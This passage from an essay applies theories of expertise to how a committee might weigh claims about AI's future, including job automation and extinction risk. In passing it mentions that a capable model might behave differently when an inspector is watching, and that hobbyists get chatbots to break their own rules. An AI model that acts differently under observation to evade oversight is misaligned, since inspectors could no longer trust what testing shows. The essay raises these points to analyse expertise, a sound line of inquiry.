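Still, some actions need more evidence than others. A foundation that pays people to study transformative AI risks wasting its money, while a government that restricts AI based on the same estimates imposes burdens on people who never accepted them. Karnofsky's case for acting early is much stronger for the foundation, and paying for research might also help start a field.

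### Whether there is a field now

Many more institutions work on the subject than in 2021, including the Forecasting Research Institute and METR. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models in 2023, and other countries followed. An international panel led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The results of the 2022 extinction tournament appeared in an established forecasting journal. In the vaccine debate, *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research* (Popa, 2025) shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. A committee might similarly hope that the new AI institutions will spare it from judging individuals.

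But phrenologists had societies and a journal too. Croce judges expertise by whether people can give true answers to disputed questions, and some people who study AI forecasting can. The tournament's findings about short-run accuracy are an example. The results are modest, but they are progress, so by Croce's standard there is now a small field with some experts on how to measure AI progress and how well people predict it.

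That doesn't make them experts on when AI will do every job or whether it will cause human extinction. A field can exist for a long time without experts on the question that outsiders most want answered. Seismologists understand why earthquakes happen and can estimate the chance of a large one in a region over several decades, but they can't say what day it will strike. They have records of thousands of earthquakes, though, and there are no records of machines overtaking humanity. Research on the origin of life may be a closer comparison. Nobody saw life on Earth begin and nobody knows how it happened, but chemists can show that some proposed explanations don't work.

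Experts on AI forecasting can similarly tell a committee which published forecasts depend on a quirk of wording, which groups have been too cautious in the past and which arguments contain a mistake. If the committee asks one of them for the probability of extinction by 2100, she can give a number, but no research in the field has yet shown that it would be better than the alignment researcher's.

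## Contributory and interactional expertise

The official has a weak claim to expertise on most of the accounts so far, but the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give her a better one. They think someone who spends years talking with the people who do a job can come to understand it about as well as they do, without ever doing it.

### Joining a community

By 2002 many sociologists of science had stopped treating expertise as something people have. They had shown that scientific disputes end partly for social reasons, and they often studied how institutions assign the label "expert." Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accepted those findings but argued that expertise is real, and that a person can have it or lack it regardless of the label. One practical reason they gave was that governments usually have to decide before a dispute ends, so they can't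 wait for hindsight to show who the experts were.

On this view, people acquire expertise by joining a community that already has it. Much of what its members know is *tacit knowledge*, which they can use but can't fully put into words. An engineer knows which odd-looking training curves to ignore, and a newcomer learns this by working and talking with her, because no textbook covers it. Collins and Evans point out that the few scientists who work on a disputed question differ from other scientists in experience, not in degrees. People with no scientific degree may have relevant experience too.

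Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert, since a person can spend decades lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it. An expert must have learned to do something that other people couldn't do straight away.

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field and advance it. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the field's spoken language, gained by immersion among its practitioners, without the ability to do its work. Collins and Evans took the distinction from their own jobs. A sociologist who studies physicists understands very little at first. After some years he may be able to talk physics with them, but he can't build a detector.

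### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known example of contributory expertise without credentials comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northwest England, and government scientists had to work out how to manage the sheep. The farmers knew a great deal about how sheep live on those hills and where the rainwater goes. They also had decades of experience with mildly radioactive pasture, because they farmed near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

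Collins and Evans see the farmers as a second small group of specialists who happened to have no certificates. A shopkeeper in the nearest town probably knew no more about radioactive sheep than one in London. Many readers took the case to show that the public has a "lay expertise" of its own, but Collins and Evans think the phrase contradicts itself, since a layperson is by definition not an expert.

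They also separate the farmers' knowledge from their ownership of the farms. Suppose some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had money at stake, and therefore a right to be heard in the political decision, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. Nearly everyone has a stake in question 4, on extinction and loss of control. That gives people a claim to a say in what governments do about AI, but it doesn't make them better at estimating the risk.

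The farmers couldn't speak the language of radiation science, which made them easier to ignore. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to learn the other's language, so the scientists could have learned the farmers'. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of medical research, and scientists then let them join discussions of how to run drug trials. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge that Steven Epstein, who studied the activists, thinks their fluency mattered less than this account suggests.

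AI probably has uncertified specialists too. Collins and Evans count computer hackers as experts, though computer companies don't welcome their help, and hobbyists who get chatbots to break their own rules may be a similar case. Nurses can contribute to question 2, because a machine that can do every job must be able to do theirs, and engineers are unlikely to know everything that nursing involves.

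### Learning by talking

Philosophers who stress practice, such as Dreyfus, doubt that anyone can understand a skill from talk alone. Collins addressed this in a debate about whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. One example was Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as completely fluent in speech. She could talk about things she had hardly been able to handle. Collins concluded that a community needs tennis players before it can have a language of tennis, but that an individual can learn the language from them without ever holding a racket.

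The boldest form of the claim is that no test using language alone could distinguish someone with the fullest interactional expertise from someone who does the work. Collins and Evans call this a conjecture, and say they didn't really believe it when they began looking for where it failed. They now think it needs changing to allow for some conditions present from birth that affect brain development.

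Collins spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometers long. A critic inside the project wanted more research on a 40-meter prototype first, in case the large machines met unknown sources of noise. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough and the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the prototype had recycled its laser light, as the large detectors would have to. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could add its own noise, although he expected only the boring kind that hard work would remove.

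Readers who have followed the argument this far may feel that they understand the physics. Collins's test is whether they could have thought of the question about laser light. But Collins didn't think his question gave him a say in building LIGO. Nothing depended on his opinion, while Barish had to act on his own opinion and take responsibility for it.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans also test interactional expertise with the *imitation game*, the parlor game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, another member and someone pretending to be one. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender passes.

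The early experiments tested people who had heard very different amounts of talk from the group they were pretending to belong to. Color-blind people grow up hearing others talk about color, so they should be good at pretending to have normal color vision. Few people grow up among those with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, so people without it should be bad at pretending to have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people fluent in a group's language from its full members, but could distinguish people who weren't fluent. In later experiments, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Both groups were pretending, so the most likely explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all day, while few sighted people spend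 much time among the blind.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins also played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered them. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers. Seven said they couldn't tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

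The rules helped Collins because they banned mathematical questions and the organizers edited out obvious signs of personal style. He notes elsewhere that the physicist Alan Sokal was struck by his skills in physics but thought such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research.

By 2015 Collins was attending about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. Markers scored each answer from 1 (did not know the physics) to 4 (knew the physics), so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows average totals.

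| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

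The specialists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave each other. A gap of two points could easily be luck in a test this small, and even the wider gaps depend on a handful of people. Still, scientists who worked in the same department as the specialists did hardly better than the social scientists. A committee hearing from a professor of computer science might keep this in mind, because one who works on databases may know little more about training language models than an interested outsider.

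The two social scientists who didn't know the field gave all nine people scores between 17 and 20. A parliamentary committee is in much the same position and might have found all nine about equally convincing.

Collins thought the physicists had answered one question wrong. He believed the main reason to put a detector underground was to escape the shifting gravitational pull of moving air. This had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Interactional expertise fades when a person stops talking to people in the field. In AI, a year away from the laboratories might weaken it as much as ten years away from gravitational-wave physics.

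A committee could test the official in the same way, with engineers asking the questions and judging the answers. It shouldn't let her answer by email, though, because she could now get help from a chatbot.

### Who decides what is technical

Collins and Evans divide a public decision into a technical part, where only people with relevant expertise have a say, and a political part, where everyone with a stake does. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, a comment on their paper, Jasanoff (2003) objected that somebody has to draw that boundary, and that drawing it is partly political. In Cumbria the scientists were in effect asking how long radioactive isotopes would last in soil and vegetation, a question the farmers could not help answer. The farmers would have been experts if the scientists had asked how to farm sheep on radioactive pasture. When a minister asks whether a new AI model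 is safe, a laboratory may take him to mean how often it gives dangerous answers in tests. Unless someone widens that question, a teacher who has watched what such models do to her pupils' work has nothing technical to contribute.

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) respond to this kind of objection in *Expertise revisited II*. They argue that politicians should choose the problem and say what matters about it, and that technical experts should then work out which fields bear on it. On this view, the scientists in Cumbria made a technical mistake, because seeing what the problem includes takes knowledge of sheep and hills, not a political outlook. Collins and his coauthors admit that neither scientists nor the public can always be trusted to choose the right fields. They would give the job to experts in the subject, helped by social scientists who understand how expertise works. They also accept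 that politics affects the choice, and that outsiders sometimes need political pressure to get their knowledge considered.

This answer works better for Cumbria than for question 4. Collins and colleagues assume that nobody in Cumbria wanted the sheep to stay radioactive longer than necessary, so the only question left was what would help. People who argue about extinction disagree about whether it is mainly a question of machine learning, of how companies and governments behave under pressure, or of the history of technology. Whoever chooses the panel therefore partly determines the answer, and someone still has to appoint the people who choose the panel.

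### How much fluency is enough

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued in 2014 for a wider notion of interactional expertise, close to the loose definition of 2002. Under that definition, a person needs enough of a field's language to interact interestingly and productively with the people who do the work. A standard that Collins took nearly ten years to meet would exclude almost everyone. Many more people would qualify under the wider definition, and Plaisance and Kennedy thought both science and democracy would gain from those people's knowledge.

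Collins and Evans reply that nobody has to pass an imitation game. A person only needs to be able to say which questions she would fail on, and whether those failures undermine the claims she wants to make. But they worry about a watered-down version that would count people as experts because they care deeply about a subject. Their example is parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their child's autism. These parents had been through something terrible, and many had strong views about the science, but they hadn't spent time among researchers, so they couldn't tell which papers researchers took seriously.

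Specialists learn whom to ignore along with the technical language. This is a kind of *meta-expertise*, the ability to judge experts or their claims. Collins learned how much it matters from a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed new support for gravitational waves he thought he had detected years before. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked physicists about it, he found he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with everyone else.

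The vaccine example is a little unfair to Plaisance and Kennedy, who also wanted people to know the key concepts, speak the language and understand the expert community. Collins and Evans object that these criteria give outsiders no way to check whether someone meets them. Their own checks, such as asking how long a person has spent among the specialists, are rough but better than nothing. Collins and Evans add that citizens who improve a technical decision usually do so by bringing contributory expertise, as the farmers did, and that this doesn't require a looser definition of interactional expertise.

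### Which practice the future of AI belongs to

Who has contributory expertise depends on the practice. The engineer contributes to building current models, and the alignment researcher contributes to studying them. Question 1 is close to the engineer's work, and question 3 is close to the alignment researcher's as long as it concerns models she can test.

Questions 2 and 4 belong to the practice of forecasting AI's long-run future, if that is a practice at all. Some people do this work full-time, with colleagues, a shared vocabulary and opinions about the quality of each other's reports. Neither the engineer nor the alignment researcher need be one of them. An engineer could spend ten years at a frontier company without reading any arguments about how fast automation would spread. On that subject she would be like the astronomers in Collins's test, who scored 19 despite working in the same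 department as the specialists.

Belonging to a community of forecasters wouldn't be enough either. Astrologers have a community, and an outsider couldn't fake the skill of drawing up a chart in front of them, so a good astrologer would presumably pass an imitation game about astrology. Collins and Evans therefore separate deciding which fields count from deciding who is good within a field. They admit to having almost nothing to say about which fields count, except that a field's expertise should be continuous with that of the scientists already working on the question. AI forecasting can meet that condition because it borrows from machine learning, economics and statistics, but this doesn't show that anybody can answer question 4.

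Collins and Evans also give a reason to expect the disagreement to last. Some sciences study a single course of events that nobody can rerun in a laboratory, and in some of these, such as the science of global warming, people's choices change the outcome. Collins and Evans don't expect specialists in such sciences to settle their debates in the foreseeable future. AI's long-run effects fit this description well, because a convincing forecast of disaster might lead governments to prevent it. Even someone fully immersed in the best community of AI forecasters could therefore find it divided.

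### What the official can pass on

Suppose the official takes an imitation game about machine learning, and the engineers who judge it can't tell her from a colleague. She evidently understands how developers build and test models. She still has no special authority on questions 2 and 4, because she learned what she knows from the laboratory staff, who don't know the answers either. They may well have taught her their opinions, though. If the staff she talks to all expect machines to do every job within ten years, she will be able to explain that view fluently, and the committee could mistake her fluency for evidence.

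An official who has learned to talk with engineers by spending time among them would be more useful if she had done the same in a second community. If she could also talk with growth economists, for example, she might notice that an engineer's predicted date assumes companies will build robot factories faster than any economist thinks likely. Noticing this would improve the forecast, though it wouldn't make her a reliable judge of the date.

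The official may also have a practice of her own. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) leaves open whether managers, sports coaches and influential critics have their own practice or only talk about someone else's. If regulating AI is a practice, the official contributes to it, and the committee should consult her before the engineer on whether inspectors could enforce a proposed rule.

Her interactional expertise is most valuable when someone makes a technical claim about an existing system. Collins and Evans describe a demonstration from July 1984, when Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said anyone not convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the wagon under the flask had no wheels. Wheels might have dug into the ground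 and made the impact worse. They also noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where one might have pierced the flask. Most television viewers would not have known to look for either.

An AI company's demonstration could leave things out in the same way. If the company says its new model passed every test for unintended goals, most members of the committee won't know what to ask next. The official can ask whether the testers gave the model the same tools and as much time to run as customers will. Collins asked Barish much the same question about the prototype. She can also find out whether specialists outside the company accept the answer, and tell the committee how strongly they agree. The minister may still decide against the specialists' advice. Collins and colleagues insist only that he must not misrepresent it, and the official is well placed to notice if he does.

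## Expertise carried over from another field and expertise in judging experts

The official learned the language of AI by spending years among engineers, but many people who speak publicly about AI never did. Some made their names in another field, such as physics or nuclear safety, and others mostly weigh what specialists tell them. Collins and Evans include both kinds of expertise in a chart they call a periodic table, in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*.

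The chart begins with abilities that nearly everyone has, such as speaking a language, and then lists five levels of specialist knowledge, with interactional and contributory expertise at the top. People can reach the lower three just by reading. The lowest, *beer-mat knowledge*, doesn't enable anyone to do anything, according to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the book. For example, knowing how a bishop moves doesn't make someone a chess player. *Popular understanding* goes deeper but works only for settled science. *Primary source knowledge* comes from reading research papers, often without knowing which ones matter to the field.

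Primary source knowledge can do great harm. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, defended his government's refusal to give pregnant women AZT, a drug that makes them less likely to pass HIV to their babies. He cited a large scientific literature on the drug's alleged dangers. In *Transmuted Expertise*, Collins and Weinel (2011) found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and hundreds that concluded the opposite. Mbeki had found real papers, but he didn't know that specialists had stopped taking the case against AZT seriously.

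The chart also covers meta-expertise, of which Collins and Evans listed five kinds in 2007. One is *referred expertise*, which is experience in one field applied to another.

### Managers who change fields

Directors of large scientific projects have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists who do that research have to respect those decisions. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) conclude from interviews with two directors that directors do this by combining interactional expertise in the new field with referred expertise from their old one.

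Gary Sanders had made such moves himself. He trained in high-energy physics, as Cohen's *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview* recounts, and became project manager of LIGO, the gravitational-wave project. He then managed the Thirty Meter Telescope for nearly 17 years, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. Barry Barish, the LIGO director who argued with Collins about the prototype, had worked with Sanders on a planned detector for a particle accelerator. Barish told CERN Courier (2020) that when he arrived in 1994, people at LIGO "were going after each other." He first shrank the project by moving out those who wouldn't contribute in the long run, then turned to its technical and management weaknesses.

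Only the second job requires much knowledge of gravitational waves. Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise along these lines. *Technical referred expertise* is technical knowledge from one field applied to another. The person who applies it needs at least interactional expertise in the new field, because she has to fit the two bodies of knowledge together. *Referred discrimination* is skill in judging specialists, gained by managing specialists in another field. A manager who has run a laboratory knows that scientists often insist that rival approaches are hopeless and that their own is simple and ready to use, and she has a sense of when to believe them.

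Collins and colleagues distinguish both kinds of expertise from supplying a service. For example, a mathematician can solve a set of equations for a laboratory without knowing what they are for, as long as the scientists there understand her work well enough to use it.

### Ways of judging experts

The table gives the kinds of meta-expertise, with examples from Collins and his coauthors.

| Kind | What the judge relies on | Example |
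|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Everyday experience of people | Giving savings to a bank and not to a stranger in the street |
| Local discrimination | Knowledge of particular experts or their workplace | Neighbors of the Sellafield nuclear plant doubted its spokesmen because it had not always been open with them |
| Technical connoisseurship | Familiarity with the results of a skill | An architect who has never laid a tile can see whether a tiler did a good job |
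| Downward discrimination | Knowing more than the person she is judging | Anyone with a little science can reject a protester's claim that genetically modified crops are radioactive |
| Referred discrimination | Experience of managing specialists elsewhere | A manager knows when to discount a scientist's claims for his own approach |

People who use ubiquitous or local discrimination turn a social judgment, such as whether someone is honest, into a technical one. Collins and Weinel call this *transmuted* expertise, and they distrust most everyday versions of it. One of their examples is Sir Walter Marshall, the electricity chairman who staged a demonstration in which a train crashed into a nuclear fuel flask. Viewers disliked his baggy suit and told-you-so manner. They may have been right to doubt the demonstration, but the suit was poor evidence against it, because he also wore it when he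 was telling the truth.

Consistency is also a weak guide, since a sudden change in a forecast may be a response to new evidence rather than a sign of unreliability. After a year of rapid progress, AI Impacts' respondents as a group brought forward their date for the automation of every task.

Everyday judgment works better for assessing conspiracy theories. Collins and Weinel argue that the best evidence for the Moon landings is that so many people could not have kept a fraud secret and that the Soviet Union would have exposed it, rather than the slow-falling dust in the films, which NASA could have faked. Similarly, the three mathematics professors in Gothenburg presumably have no AI product to sell, which counts against the idea that warnings about extinction are just a sales pitch by AI companies, but doesn't show that the professors are right.

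Local discrimination gives company employees a kind of authority that doesn't depend on technical skill. An office manager who has seen her company skip its own safety tests can tell a committee to distrust its safety claims, even if she couldn't explain the tests. Her evidence helps establish whether the company is honest about its present systems, but it is much less useful for predicting what later ones will do.

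The category of connoisseurship fits people who use AI every day. A translator can tell whether a model has translated a contract well without knowing how developers trained it. Her judgment is useful evidence on one small part of question 2, about when AI will do every job, but she has no similar familiarity with plumbing or surgery.

Downward discrimination works only on people who know less than the judge. The engineer can use it on a commentator who says that a language model only looks up stored answers. But neither of the two alignment researchers who disagree about extinction can use it on the other, and nobody has been shown to know more than both of them. A review of the 2007 book in American Scientist objects that its scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but works less well when many specialties compete. On question 2, the engineer may find the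 economist naive about what models can do, while the economist finds the engineer naive about how slowly businesses change, and both could be right.

Collins and Weinel think that people who study how science works have a further skill, *sociological discrimination*. They can tell whether specialists still disagree about something that is controversial in public. In the public controversy over AZT, specialists no longer did. By this test the dispute about extinction is genuine, because respected AI researchers are on both sides of it. A sociologist can use this skill to tell the committee that the dispute is genuine, but not which side to believe.

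### What carries over to AI

Suppose an engineer who has spent her career in nuclear safety reads an AI company's safety report. She has seen many weak safety arguments, so she may notice that the company tested only the accidents it had thought of. She also knows how organizations come to ignore warnings, for instance when managers punish people who report small failures. None of this requires her to know how a model learns. But her failure statistics don't carry over, because they come from decades of records on pumps and valves. Unlike a valve, a capable model might behave differently when an inspector is watching, which is much of the difficulty with question 3, about unintended goals. She would have to learn a good deal from the alignment researcher before she could adapt her methods to that problem.

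In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. His research is relevant to how capable neural networks might become, and he could quickly spot a mistake about how they learn. But comparing the three dangers also requires some knowledge of viruses, weapons and governments. According to *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World article about Collins and Evans's approach, scientists are best qualified on a narrow set of technical matters close to their own specialties. Hinton may have learned enough about the other subjects to make the comparison, but his signature doesn't show whether he has.

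*Epistemic trespassing* is the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts passing judgment in fields where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, the great chemist who later promoted vitamin C. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads Ballantyne's essay as a long argument that experts should stay within their own fields, and asks who gets to decide where the boundaries are. That is a fair question about AI, because if the risk of extinction belongs to no field, everyone who discusses it is trespassing, and the term no longer distinguishes Hinton from anyone else.

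Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against extinction forecasts is easier to examine because they published their reasoning. Their general point about scoring forecasts of rare events carried over well from statistics. But their two imaginary forecasters answered different questions, while people in forecasting tournaments usually answer the same ones. A tournament organizer might have noticed this immediately, and technical referred expertise depends on such details.

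Holden Karnofsky's 2021 case for taking transformative AI seriously looks more like referred discrimination. He relied on specialists' reports and reviews, and judging research in unfamiliar subjects was a large part of his job at the foundation. He also complained that AI researchers hadn't thought hard about timing, which is the kind of gap a manager learns to notice. His position resembled Barish's at LIGO in this respect. But Barish learned that he had chosen his people and his design well enough when LIGO eventually detected gravitational waves, and Karnofsky has had no comparable result.

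### Superforecasters as judges of experts

One defense of consulting the superforecaster about AI is that he has meta-expertise, so he doesn't need expertise in the subject. He listens to specialists who disagree, notices who is overconfident or has ignored an obvious objection, and gives each specialist's view the right weight.

Some forecasters rely largely on other people. In a study of economic forecasting summarized in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Robert Evans found that forecasters adjust the numbers from their models after talking with academics, policymakers and business people. Some also run private clubs where they advise clients and get inside knowledge in return. However, Evans was explaining what makes the forecasts credible, and a credible forecast can still be wrong.

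A superforecaster's claim to expertise rests on his track record, which shows only that his final answers were good. He might have reached them by judging experts well, by knowing the subjects, or by starting from sensible reference classes. Collins and Evans consider credentials, track record and experience as signs of expertise. They prefer experience because people new to a debate, such as the Cumbrian farmers, have no track record in it.

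An experiment could separate skill at judging experts from forecasting skill carried over from other fields. Researchers would ask superforecasters a set of questions, show them the arguments of specialists who disagree, and ask again. If superforecasters are good judges of experts, their answers should improve more than those of laypeople who read the same arguments. Their second answers should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as averaging the specialists' forecasts.

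The rule matters because a judge can do better than chance and still add nothing. Suppose each of 100 yes-or-no questions comes with two specialists, one who is right 80 percent of the time and one who is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who chooses between them by coin toss can expect 70 correct answers. A superforecaster who identifies the better specialist three times out of four can expect 75. Someone who simply chooses the specialist with the better past score could expect about 80.

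The 2022 extinction tournament offers a hint about how well superforecasters judge experts, though it was not designed to test this. Superforecasters could read the specialists' arguments but still doubted the AI experts too much. They were right to doubt the climate experts' hopes for cheap hydrogen. This looks more like a general habit of doubting enthusiasts than an ability to tell which ones deserve doubt, but the evidence is weak, since it consists of only four closely related AI results and one hydrogen price. If superforecasters and AI experts now roughly agree about METR's task lengths, the superforecasters may have become better judges of AI experts, or they may just have noticed that their own earlier forecasts were too low.

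A deeper objection to relying on meta-expertise for question 4 is that choosing the best specialist helps only if at least one of them knows something. If both specialists in the example were right half the time, the superforecaster could expect 50 correct answers no matter how well he chose between them.

Collins's *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups* rejects every definition that makes expertise depend on being right, so on his view a person can be an expert and be wrong. The superforecaster could then still have meta-expertise, because he could correctly pick out the experts on AI risk even if none of them knew the answer. But this would not help a committee that wanted a probability.

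A judge of experts can also be useful by showing that the experts know less than they think. He might notice that twenty researchers who seem to agree all rely on the same paper, or that a researcher's argument for 70 percent supports nothing more definite than "possible." He can discover either without knowing the true probability. But once he has set the specialists' numbers aside, he needs a basis for his own. A weak case for a high number isn't enough to justify a low one like the one most superforecasters gave. If he reasons that extinctions are rare, or that new technologies have never caused one, he is making a claim about AI, and he needs expertise in AI to defend it.

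## Expertise about systems that have not been built

Nobody can be an expert on question 4 without knowing something about AI systems that don't exist yet. A sceptic might say that this settles the matter, and not only for question 4:

1. To be an expert on something, a person must have had contact with it, by learning truths about it, practicing on it or spending time among people who work with it.
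2. Nobody can have contact with something that doesn't exist.
3. Future AI systems don't exist.
4. Therefore nobody is an expert on future AI systems.

This argument is broader than the one from Goldman's minimum because it doesn't depend on how accurate anyone's forecasts have been. If it is sound, the superforecaster could correctly predict a thousand benchmark results and still not be an expert on next year's models.

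### Whether experts need contact

Ordinary cases seem to conflict with the first premise. A structural engineer who reads the plans for a bridge can know that it would collapse under a loaded truck, and if people listen to her, that bridge will never exist. Shanteau lists test pilots among the experts who perform well, though nobody has practiced on an aircraft before its first flight. Barry Barish was an expert on how to detect gravitational waves when Collins argued with him in 2000 about noise in LIGO's large detectors, though nobody detected one until 2015.

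| Account of expertise | What an expert on a future AI system needs | Must that system exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-linked | Enough true beliefs about it, and reliable answers to new questions | No |
| Evidence-linked | More and better evidence about it than most people have | No, but something must provide the evidence |
| Skill | Practice with feedback | No, but similar systems must |
| Functional | The ability to help others with problems about it, or to advance research on it | No |
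| Reputational | People who regard her as an expert | No |
| Immersion | Years among people with a relevant practice | No, but the practice must |

Most of these accounts still require contact with something informative. The structural engineer knows how steel behaves, the pilot has flown similar aircraft, and Barish had Einstein's theory and a 40-meter prototype. So the sceptic can adopt a weaker premise, that an expert on a future system needs contact with something that shows what it will be like. The sceptic then has to show that nothing available today is informative enough, not just that the system doesn't exist yet.

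The third premise is also too broad. The model that will be tested on next year's benchmark may already be in training, and the engineer may have used an early version of it.

### Knowing tomorrow's discoveries today

Two philosophers have argued that some facts about future technology are out of reach however much people study. The first is Karl Popper, who claimed in 1957 to have refuted the idea that history follows laws that allow scientists to predict its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument, which begins with three steps:

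1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Mises Wire explains that if people could predict a future piece of knowledge, they would already have it, so it wouldn't be future knowledge.

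That contradiction arises only when someone predicts *what* people will discover. On the morning of an election, a voter can predict that she will know the winner by midnight without knowing who it will be. Similarly, the engineer can predict without contradicting herself that her company will find a cheaper way to train models within two years, though she might be wrong. Popper accepted part of this. He wrote that his argument left room for economists, for example, to predict what will happen under given conditions.

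His argument still makes question 2 harder. The effect of a discovery often depends on its content. For example, a method that lets a capable model run on a phone would spread through the economy very differently from one that needs a new power station. The growth economist can correctly predict that somebody will make an important discovery and still get the date of full automation badly wrong because she couldn't predict what the discovery would be.

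Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because predicting it requires already having the concept.

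MacIntyre also argued that a person who hasn't yet decided between two actions can't predict which she will choose. An AI company that hasn't settled on a design for its next model is in this position. An outsider might predict the company's choice, but he can't predict the choices he has yet to make himself, and the companies all react to one another.

The wheel example works because "wheel" names a design. Someone in the Stone Age could have correctly predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares AI to artificial hearts and lungs, which do some of the work of an organ and may look nothing like it. A doctor who had never seen an artificial heart could still say that it must pump about five liters of blood a minute in a resting adult. Question 2 also describes machines by what they do and what they cost,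 so people can understand it without knowing the design.

Some descriptions of future AI are too vague to test. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemic against AI speculation, Grba (2025) complains that vague terms such as "artificial superintelligence" leave room for unfounded claims. This is true of some of the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many defined an out-of-control system partly by inner states such as consciousness or self-awareness. Nobody could tell from the outside whether a system met such a definition. But a system could do every job, or take control of a country's power grid, whether or not it was conscious.

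How much MacIntyre's argument rules out depends on where future systems come from. If they are larger versions of today's models, people already have the main concepts needed to describe them. If they depend on an idea as new as the wheel once was, nobody can yet describe how they will work. In that case, an alignment researcher who studies today's training methods may be studying the wrong thing.

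### Treating a possible machine as a real one

Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, objects in *If and Then* that claims about technologies nobody has built often begin with an "if" and end as though it had already come true. His main targets were claims that nanotechnology would let people live forever or connect their minds to machines.

One of his examples is aging. If scientists could stop people from aging, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But some people go from there to claiming that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. He contrasts this with how people who worried about global warming first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then discussed what to do about it.

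People can also mistake the probability of one step in a scenario for the probability of the whole scenario. Suppose the alignment researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company will train a certain kind of system by 2035 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it will lose control of the system. Her probability that both will happen is 5 percent. A committee that spends the afternoon discussing how control might be lost may remember the 50 percent figure instead of the 5 percent.

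Nordmann accuses Bostrom of a related mistake about AI. Bostrom had written that it was at least as unwarranted to assume human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility that somebody would build it within 50 years. Nordmann thinks Bostrom moved from "we can't be sure it is impossible" to treating the two possibilities as equally likely, which puts the burden of proof on the doubters. This is a little unfair, since a possibility can deserve some thought without being as likely as not. But Nordmann is right that people can't judge how much thought it deserves from uncertainty alone.

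Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation uses it up. One reply is that people should divide their attention according to how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a fairly unlikely disaster can deserve a lot. But applying this standard requires a rough probability, and Nordmann complains that people skip the work of finding one.

Dismissing a future as incredible is also a forecast, and one of Nordmann's examples has since been tested. A workshop had noted that paralyzed patients could spell out words through a brain–machine interface at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and that if progress continued at this rate, they might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted it, partly because he saw no path from these devices to transmitting thoughts. In 2023 two research teams reported in *Nature* that implants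 had let paralyzed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop was too optimistic, but not absurdly so, and Nordmann was right that the devices would not transmit thoughts. They pick up the brain's signals for trying to speak.

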